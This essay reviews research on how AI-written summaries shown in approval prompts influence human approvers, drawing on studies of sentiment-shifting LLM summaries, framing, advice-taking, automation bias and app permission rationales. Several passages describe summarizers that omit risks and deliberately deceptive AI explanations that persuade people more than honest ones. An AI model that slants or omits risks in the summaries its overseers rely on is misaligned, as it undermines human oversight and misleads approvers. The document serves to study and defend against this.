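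The first preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reported 21.86% for four models. The increase came from Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, two newer models that Alessa and colleagues added during peer review. These two changed the sentiment of 27% to 28% of the reviews and 42% to 46% of the interviews, while the other four changed 22% to 26% of the interviews. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the comparison gives no sign that newer models keep closer to the source.

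Some of the 26% is probably labelling error. When Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with the star ratings of 500 reviews, 92% matched. If the other 8% were mistakes, and the model made mistakes on sources and summaries independently, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if no summary changed anything. Labelling error probably accounts for less than that, since the model may make the same mistake on a source and its summary.

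The changes did not consistently favour the product. In the preprint's figures for Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for the fourth. About 4% changed from neutral or negative to positive. For three of the four models, upward and downward changes were about equally common, so their summaries mostly made reviews blander.

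Alessa and colleagues also measured emphasis by splitting each source into thirds and comparing each third with the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* gives an example in which a customer starts by praising a Samsung tablet, then complains about its storage, connection and battery, and ends by returning it. The model's summary presented the complaints as minor drawbacks alongside the tablet's strengths. A summarizer with the same bias would be unreliable for a long command whose only risky step comes at the end.

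### The test with 70 people

Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people online to test whether such changes affect decisions. The participants chose between manufacturers of household products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They chose the product in 52% of cases after reading the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, and in 84% of cases after reading a summary that a model had wrongly made positive. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

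The increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, although the paper's abstract says that people were "32% more likely" to buy.

The result shows the effect of a badly distorted summary, and a typical summary would have a much smaller effect. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. If about 4% of review summaries turn positive in this way and each adds 32 points, the average effect across all summaries is about 1.3 points. Changes from positive to neutral are more frequent and would presumably lower this average.

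The effect also can't be attributed to framing alone, because the summaries dropped complaints as well as softening the tone. They also replaced a long review with a short one, which might have made a difference by itself. A peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that it could not show whether models are worse than people. Finally, a starting rate of 52% gives wording about as much room as possible to change decisions.

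The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing the distortions, including a plain instruction to preserve the sentiment of the source. Some helped particular models on particular tasks, but none worked for every model. A method that gave less weight to negative words slightly reduced changes in sentiment but, according to ScienceBlog, worsened the bias toward the beginning of the text.

Summaries in a working product may lean more clearly in one direction. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the AI summaries for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, average sentiment was 0.94 in the summaries and 0.71 in the reviews. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, which are the ones travellers most need to be warned about.

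Quan and Shen's sentiment measure probably exaggerates the gap. Their software gives each text one score based on its positive and negative words. A summary that mentions many strengths and a few complaints can score close to +1, while a single angry review scores below zero and pulls down the reviews' average. Even a fair summary of a good hotel could therefore look too positive. This explains less of the result for poor hotels, whose summaries should contain more complaints.

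### A field experiment with car buyers

Laboratory participants often have little besides the text to go on. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues instead tested summaries on people spending their own money. For nine months, they randomly varied what 152,634 visitors to an Asian car-sales website saw on each car's page. The average car cost about $62,000. One group saw no summary of the customer reviews. The others saw either a balanced summary of strengths and weaknesses or a summary of strengths only, which was labeled "Human Editor-Generated", labeled "AI-Generated" or given no source label.

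The appointment rates below are shares of visitor-car pairs, where each pair is one visitor and one car that visitor looked at. Each group had roughly 70,000 pairs.

| Summary | Source label | Dealer appointments | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
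| Strengths only | Human | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised appointments from 2.51% to 2.70%. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Choi and colleagues' statistical model, the effect on appointments was 0.04 on roughly the same scale as *d*, about an eighth of Kühberger's average for laboratory studies. One would expect a small effect, because these people could read dozens of reviews on the same site, talk to a dealer and take their time. An approver facing a permission prompt can do few of these things.

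With the AI label, omission had a much larger effect on purchases. Visitors who saw a balanced summary under that label made the most appointments but bought only 38 cars, while those who saw only strengths made fewer appointments and bought 87. Choi and colleagues suggest that people trusted the AI to have processed every review, so the strengths seemed worth exploring and the weaknesses became alarming once $62,000 was at stake. The pattern was stronger for cars with more reviews and higher ratings, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not ask buyers what they thought.

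If the explanation is right, labelling a summary as AI-written made readers give more weight to the weaknesses it listed, rather than simply discount the whole summary. A summarizer would therefore have had more to gain by leaving the weaknesses out. But the purchase figures are based on small numbers, and the human label produced no comparable gap between balanced and one-sided summaries (97 cars against 110). An approval is more like the purchase than the appointment in that it commits the user to an action that may be hard to undo.

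### Whether access to the facts removes the effect

In the beef experiment, some participants tasted the meat. The label still affected their ratings, but less than it affected the ratings of people who had only read it.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), 198 students at Penn State each made four choices between a certain outcome and a gamble in October 2026. Two scenarios, a disease outbreak and a threatened reserve fund, described the options by what they would save, and the other two, a storm and a wildfire, by what they would lose. Before choosing, the students could open up to four of seven cards with further details, such as cost, reliability and the worst case.

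| Cards opened | Chose the certain option, gain wording | Chose the certain option, loss wording | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 points | 8 to 30 |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 points | −18 to 12 |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 points | −6 to 17 |

The gap is clear only among decisions made with almost no extra information. The experiment cannot show that reading the cards removed the framing effect, because the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with. The scenarios about losses always came last, when students were opening fewer cards, and they dealt with different topics from the scenarios about gains, so the 19-point gap itself could partly reflect topic or fatigue.

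Most of the details on the cards also counted against the gamble, and together the cards described the outcomes both as things kept and as things lost. A student who opened several might have moved toward the certain option because of the new arguments, or because the cards supplied the description that the original problem had left out.

The data on how often the students opened the cards are easier to interpret. In 41% of the 792 decisions, they opened at most one card, although opening another took only a click and nothing in the task was urgent. Across all decisions, they chose the certain option 11 percentage points more often in the scenarios about gains. An approval prompt with a "show details" button gives users a similar choice, and the details don't protect those who never press it.

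Wording may change people's choices without changing what information they look for. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger (2014), who tracked which information people opened in the disease problem. People searched the same way under both wordings, even where their choices differed. A designer therefore cannot rely on an alarming description to lead people to the right evidence, or treat normal-looking search behaviour as a sign that the wording had no effect.

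### Models as readers of framed text

A summarizer works from logs, documentation and web pages written by others, and it may pass their slant on to the approver. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured how much a model's recommendation depends on wording. They wrote 240 scenarios about consequential decisions in health, finance, careers and law, with the chance of a good outcome set at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Each scenario had one version that stated the chance of success and another that stated the chance of failure. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

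The answer changed with the wording in 32.41% of the 6,644 comparisons. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. In 1,301 comparisons the model was uncertain when it read about success and said no when it read about failure, and in another 681 it said yes to the success wording and was uncertain about the failure wording. These make up 92% of the changes, so when the answer changed, the failure wording nearly always made it more negative. Chance variation accounts for only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7% of the time when the same text was repeated and 34% of the time when the texts had opposite wording.

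The rate varied from 63% for GPT-4o-mini to 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before they answer, both changed their recommendation in about a third of comparisons. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another experiment by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) in which reasoning models were insensitive to framing when they chose between gambles. Giving consistent advice may be harder because the scenarios do not specify how much certainty is enough for a "yes", so the model has to decide.

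The slant also affected the wording of the answers. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of model answers without knowing which version of the source text had produced each one. On a five-point scale, the answers to texts about failure made the action seem riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and were more directive (3.55 against 3.23). These differences are modest, and nobody tested whether they would change a reader's decision, but they show how the writer of the source text could influence an approver who never sees it.

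More persuasive source texts can also shift model recommendations. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) tested 19 techniques from advertising and communication research on models that compare products using web articles. The techniques changed the rankings of all seven models, including GPT-5.4.

Giving a model more to read does not reliably reduce the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their card experiment on six language models, all of which answered without a reasoning step. With no cards, the gap between gain and loss wording was 27 to 79 points. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. As with the students, the content of the cards favoured the certain option, so GPT-4.1's improvement may partly reflect a push toward that option.

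Zhang and colleagues found that when the text gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure, changes of recommendation fell from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the level of ordinary variation between repeated answers. Instructing the model to work out the missing probability and ignore the wording reduced the rate only to 22.83%. In the deletion example, stating both chances would mean giving the summarizer a record that reads "288 files with a backup, 12 without". The model's advice would then depend less on which number the record mentioned, though it could still be consistently wrong about whether losing 12 files is acceptable.

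## Experiments on advice-taking and automation bias

An approver who reads a summary is taking advice, and psychologists have a standard way to measure how much advice people take. In a judge-adviser experiment, one participant, the judge, estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of it, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moves, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

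$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an approver guesses that 30 of the 300 files have no backup. She then sees the summarizer's estimate of 5 and revises hers to 20. The two estimates were 25 apart and she moved hers by 10, so the weight of advice is 10/25, or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely.

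### How much people discount advice

Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice is 0.39. If the judge and the adviser are equally well informed and make independent errors, the best answer is the average of their estimates, which means a weight of 0.5. Most people therefore give advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

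In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgment task, then offered them advice without telling them how well they were doing. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility. An approver might rely more on the summary of a risky action for the same reason.

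*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) also found that people discount advice, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. In *Receiving other people's advice*, better-informed judges discounted advice more, and judges gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate.

Judges' beliefs about the adviser make some difference to how much weight they give the advice. The average weight is 0.48 when experimenters present the adviser as good and 0.32 when they present the adviser as poor, so an adviser presented as poor still has two-thirds of the influence of one presented as good. When judges know nothing about the adviser, the weight is 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for matters of opinion or forecasts. "How many files have no backup?" has a definite answer, but "Is this deletion safe to approve?"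 is partly a matter of opinion, so human approvers may give more weight to a summarizer's verdict than to the facts it reports.

A partial shift changes a decision only if it takes the approver past her limit. Suppose she accepts risks of up to 10%, and the summary implies a risk of 2%. If she gives the summary a weight of 0.39, a first estimate of 14% falls to 9.3% and she approves, but a first estimate of 20% falls only to 13% and she refuses.

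The same average can also come from very different responses. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that judges often keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's outright instead of combining the two. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analyses past experiments with a model that handles all-or-nothing responses separately from partial ones. An average of 0.39 among approvers could mean that most ignore the summary and a large minority follow it completely.

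AI advisers get roughly as much weight as human ones. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51 when estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They moved toward the advice whether it improved or worsened their estimates, and moved further under time pressure. People may copy advice almost entirely when the task is to write something. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a quarter of the plans submitted after reading AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of plans by people who received none.

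In judge-adviser experiments, the judge answers a question and then receives advice on that same question. A summary that never mentions backups gives the approver no estimate of how many files lack one. If she has already guessed that 30 do, she has no other number to move toward and should keep most of her concern. An approver who has never thought about backups has no such concern in the first place.

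### Confidence and track record

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that confident advisers lost credibility when participants could see that they had been wrong. When information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Confidence also made participants less interested in buying information about an adviser's past performance, which might have exposed a bad adviser.

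Similar cues affect how much people trust language models. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a model. When the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A summary such as "Delete 300 old files to free space on the shared drive" expresses no doubt, even if the model that wrote it had no information about whether the files were backed up.

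Seeing a computer fail can make people less willing to take its advice over a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

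In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice under different labels and did not show them its errors. When people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, the weight of advice was 0.45 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Both sets of results fit a pattern in which people trust a computer at first and stop when they see it make mistakes. Approvers rarely find out that a summary left something out, so an omission would seldom make them lose this early trust in a summarizer.

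*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to a language model's track record. Psychology students answered 30 questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The researchers told only some students the correct answer after each conversation.

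In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The third experiment also included students who saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer. The table shows how many students switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

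| Student's first answer | Form of advice | Feedback | Model right on all four earlier questions | Model wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct | One line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
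| Confident and correct | One line | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed a model that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Trust started high and fell only when students learned of the model's mistakes. Even then, they could not tell whether it was making errors or misleading them on purpose. In a fourth experiment, which included feedback, 83% of participants followed a language model's advice and 65% followed another participant's.

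These percentages are probably too high for permission prompts. The researchers chose questions people find difficult, nothing was at stake, and they told the model to be as persuasive as possible. A typical approval summary gives more of a reason than the one-line message but does not argue back as the model did in conversation. The finding that feedback matters is more likely to apply to permission prompts.

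People do not always follow an adviser they find convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated a language model's advice more highly than a person's before deciding how much money to give to charity, but neither changed the amount they gave. Advice may influence people less when they are deciding what to do with their own money than when they are answering a physics question they find confusing.

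### Reading the advice first

The judges in these experiments had formed an opinion before they saw any advice. Most approvers see the summary along with the request, before they have any view of the action, so they have no first estimate to stick to. The average weight of 0.39 is therefore probably too low an estimate of how much a summary can influence them.

People are somewhat less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 decisions, made by 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. With one more point of confidence, a person who would have switched half the time would switch 37% of the time.

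Yaniv (2012) prevented some participants from forming their own estimate before they saw other people's opinions. These participants gave more accurate estimates than those who had formed a view first, although they felt less confident. Suspending judgment helped because the opinions were useful, so the same openness to a slanted summary would make people less accurate.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) varied whether 19 veterinary radiologists recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Asking approvers to judge an action before reading its summary could likewise reduce the influence of accurate summaries as much as that of misleading ones.

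Order also matters for written summaries. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with the seller's description. One group then read an AI summary of the customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews. The other group read the reviews first. Everyone rated each product on a five-point scale after every step.

The researchers estimated with a statistical model that the summary moved attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. They could correct a first impression left by the summary, but the summary did much less to change a first impression left by the reviews. Placing the records below the summary in an approval prompt could therefore still correct the impression left by the summary, if the approver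 reads them.

Negative summaries influenced attitudes much more than positive ones. When the summary came first, a negative one lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. The seller's description may have left little room for attitudes to rise, and the researchers rewrote the summaries by hand to make them entirely positive or negative. If approvals follow the same pattern, praising an action in a summary does little to win approval. Leaving out the risk does more, because the approver never reads the kind of statement that would have influenced her most.

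Participants often failed to notice this influence. The summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%. Approvers who are asked whether a summary swayed them are therefore likely to underestimate its effect.

### Disclosing an adviser's bias

One possible safeguard is telling approvers that the summarizer tends to favour approval. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested a similar disclosure with jars of coins. Participants saw each jar only from a distance and guessed how much money it contained, with help from advisers who could inspect it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

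Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who stood to gain from high guesses suggested about $20 when the listener did not know this and about $24 when the listener knew. Listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore points out that people who learn of a conflict of interest still have to work out how much it has affected the advice.

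The researchers suggest that disclosure gave advisers both a moral licence and a strategic reason to exaggerate, since they expected listeners to discount their advice. A language model unaware of the disclosure cannot react to it. The listeners' failure to discount the advice enough is therefore more relevant to summarizers than the advisers' exaggeration.

Later studies confirm parts of this result. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, again found that disclosure could make advice more biased, and that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Sah (2019) repeated the main study of advisers and also found more bias with disclosure. Like Cain and colleagues, she found that disclosure did little or nothing to make listeners discount the advice more.

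Other experiments found no harm from disclosure. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that in experiments with positive results, it is often unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The evidence that disclosure can fail to protect listeners is stronger than the evidence that it reliably makes them worse off.

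A warning about errors may work better than a disclosure of interests. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. These participants could check the AI's answers against the images.

Neither kind of notice helps much when a summary omits a fact. A listener who knows that an estimate of $24 is inflated can lower it, but an approver who reads "This summary may be incomplete" does not know which fact is missing. She can check the request herself or, as with a blanket warning, become warier of every request.

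### Errors of commission and omission

Research on aircraft automation distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons in response to events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do.

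Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always correct. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

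The aid still improved overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. People gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would lower overall performance if it failed on more than about 20% of events. This calculation counts every event equally. A summarizer that fails mainly on harmful requests could do net harm at a much lower failure rate, because each of those failures does more damage.

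The students underrated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

The experiment with unannounced events is the closest to the case of a summarizer that omits a risk. The students had accurate gauges but came to rely on the aid to prompt them to look. An approver who expects summaries to mention missing backups may similarly stop checking whether backups exist.

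It can be reasonable for an approver to rely on a summarizer's silence about risks. If 1% of requests carry a serious risk and the summarizer mentions 94% of those risks, a request with no risk mentioned has about a 0.06% chance of carrying one, which may not justify even a half-minute check. The approver makes a mistake if the summarizer leaves out risks more often than she assumes. Alberdi (2009) warns that calling such errors "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong remedy, because they have several causes and training does not address all of them.

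Skitka's report also covers four ways to reduce the errors, tested on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling students during training that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each message made no clear difference. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions.

In three further studies, participants read scenarios that stated the computer's advice, the gauge readings and the reliability of each. They showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people show automation bias because they fail to look for other evidence, rather than because they see it and dismiss it. By that reasoning, printing "12 files without a backup" on the approval prompt should help more than reminding the approver to check.

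Experience gives limited protection against complacency and automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

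### A medical trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

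Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, although this was optional.

Both groups had access to AI recommendations, so the trial cannot show whether flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than having none. It also tested advice that contained errors rather than omissions. Omitting a risk from a summary might have a smaller effect on a physician who already had a diagnosis in mind, and a larger one on an approver who relied on the summary to learn of problems.

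Doctors do not always adopt what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely determine from a consultation's notes whether a chatbot had assisted. Doctors in that trial could question the patient themselves, whereas an approver with only a summary has no comparable source of information.

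### When explanations help

Explanations often make bad advice more convincing rather than easier to spot. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The joint decisions were no more accurate than when participants saw the AI's answer with only its confidence.

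Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can help people reject wrong AI answers under some conditions. An AI told participants which exit a maze led to, and in some cases an explanation showed the route. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes because participants could find the way themselves. In hard mazes, checking the route was much quicker than solving the maze, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers with the explanation. The benefit depended on how easy the explanation was to check.

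The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the deletion example, the approver cannot easily test the statement "These files are left over from an old project", but within seconds she can confirm "The backup log lists 288 of these 300 files", which comes with a link to the other 12. If the summarizer leaves out backups, she has no claim about them to check, even if checking would be easy.

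The format of the explanation can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses when a language model gave its standard answer and 30% when it explained its reasoning step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they followed 63% to 80% of its wrong top suggestions. A list of alternatives may make an answer look more thorough than it is. A summary that listed three minor risks but left out the missing backups could have the same effect.

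*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's explanations with Wikipedia passages for checking facts. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not produce better results overall than the passages alone.

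In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI Systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how honest and deliberately deceptive explanations from a language model affected 1,192 people's judgments of claims such as news headlines. The deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than the honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong "true" or "false" label without an explanation did. People found the deceptive explanations less credible when the reasoning did not support the conclusion, but a tendency to think reflectively did not reliably protect them.

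Knowledge of the subject gives some protection against false arguments. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, when students were unsure of their answer, the model was as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. On the first question they discussed, which the students had answered confidently, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 57% of the time when it argued for a false one. An approver who knows the shared drive well may therefore catch a false claim that every file has a backup but still miss an omission.

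Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How Do I Fool You?"*, tested explanations that mislead by omission. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed law students different explanations of it. Students were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model when the explanation replaced race and gender with related features as when it mentioned them. The misleading explanation closely matched the model's decisions, so comparing the two would not have exposed the omission. Checking an approval summary sentence by sentence would likewise not reveal what it leaves out.

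## Experiments on permission prompts that carry the requester's reasons

When a phone app requests access to the camera or the user's location, the operating system asks the user to allow or deny it. The app's developer can add an explanation, called a rationale or purpose string, such as "Access to camera is required to make new photos". If the user allows access, the app gets the same access whether the explanation is true, false or empty. The developer also chooses which permission to request, but experiments can measure how the explanation alone affects the user's decision.

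### Whether adding a reason raises approvals

Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, tested explanations soon after Apple introduced them on the iPhone. Participants saw screenshots of permission requests with and without an explanation, called a purpose string. According to Xu's slide presentation about the paper, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 participants approved 74% of the requests with an explanation and 66% of those without one.

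Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, found a larger effect on Android. Each of their 473 participants tried four interactive mock-ups of apps, each of which ended with a permission request. The request came when the app opened or when the user reached the feature that needed the permission, with or without an explanation. Participants granted 74% of the requests made at opening without an explanation and 92% of those made at the feature with one. The explanation multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73, and the later timing multiplied them by 1.48. Starting from 74%, those ratios imply an approval rate of about 89% with the explanation alone and 81% with the later timing alone.

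Explanations also made participants feel better informed, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the request came at opening and 0.3 points when it came later. Yet only 49% of answers were correct when the researchers asked what the explanation was. The effect on approvals was about the same among participants who remembered at least one explanation. Every explanation included a plausible purpose and followed the same template, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of merely including a sentence.

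A larger experiment found no effect. In *Approximate vs Precise* (2026), Berke and Johnson, two researchers at Google, showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-share app. One group saw no reasons. The others saw reasons that the researchers had written to be informative, uninformative ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or to mention advertising. The table shows how many participants allowed access.

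| Reason | Wallpaper app | News app | Ride-share app |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 84.5% | 97.9% |
| Informative | 56.2% | 82.8% | 97.5% |
| Uninformative | 56.1% | 80.5% | 97.3% |
| Mentions advertising | 57.9% | 84.4% | 97.7% |

Approval was never higher with a reason than without one. For the wallpaper app, the confidence interval for the effect of the informative reason runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 2, so an increase as large as the one Tan and colleagues measured is unlikely in this setting. *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) reports the same result from an experiment with the same number of participants. Berke and Johnson thank Smith and Jain for help with the survey, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment. Smith and Jain also surveyed 323 Android developers, many of whom expected more users to grant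 access if apps had to give reasons.

The results may disagree because participants in the two earlier experiments saw requests both with and without reasons, which may have made a missing reason look suspicious. Berke and Johnson's control group never saw a reason, so its members could not make that comparison. People who use an agent with a summary on every prompt can rarely make it either. The studies also displayed reasons differently. Elbitar and colleagues put theirs in a separate window that participants saw before the permission request, while Berke and Johnson put theirs in the request itself, where people could more easily skip them. All three experiments used hypothetical choices, so none shows how people behave when their own data is at stake.

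### Whether the content of the reason matters

If reasons work by informing people, they should increase *d′*, the measure of how well people tell good requests from bad ones. If people respond merely to the presence of a reason, only the criterion should change, meaning how readily they approve requests overall.

Berke and Johnson's results allow a rough test of whether reasons helped participants distinguish an app that needs the user's location from one that does not. A ride-share app needs it and a wallpaper app does not, so approving the ride-share request can count as correct and approving the wallpaper request as a mistake. By this measure, *d′* was 1.80 with no reason, 1.80 with the informative reason, 1.77 with the uninformative one and 1.80 with the one that mentioned advertising. Participants distinguished between the apps quite well, but no better with a reason than without one.

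The "informative" reason for the wallpaper app was a vague promise to improve the service and provide "a better experience". In the advertising version, users read that the app would use their location to "optimize our ads and marketing strategies", which they might have objected to, but this made no measurable difference either. An honest summary that mentions a drawback in the middle of a sentence may therefore do little to prevent a bad approval.

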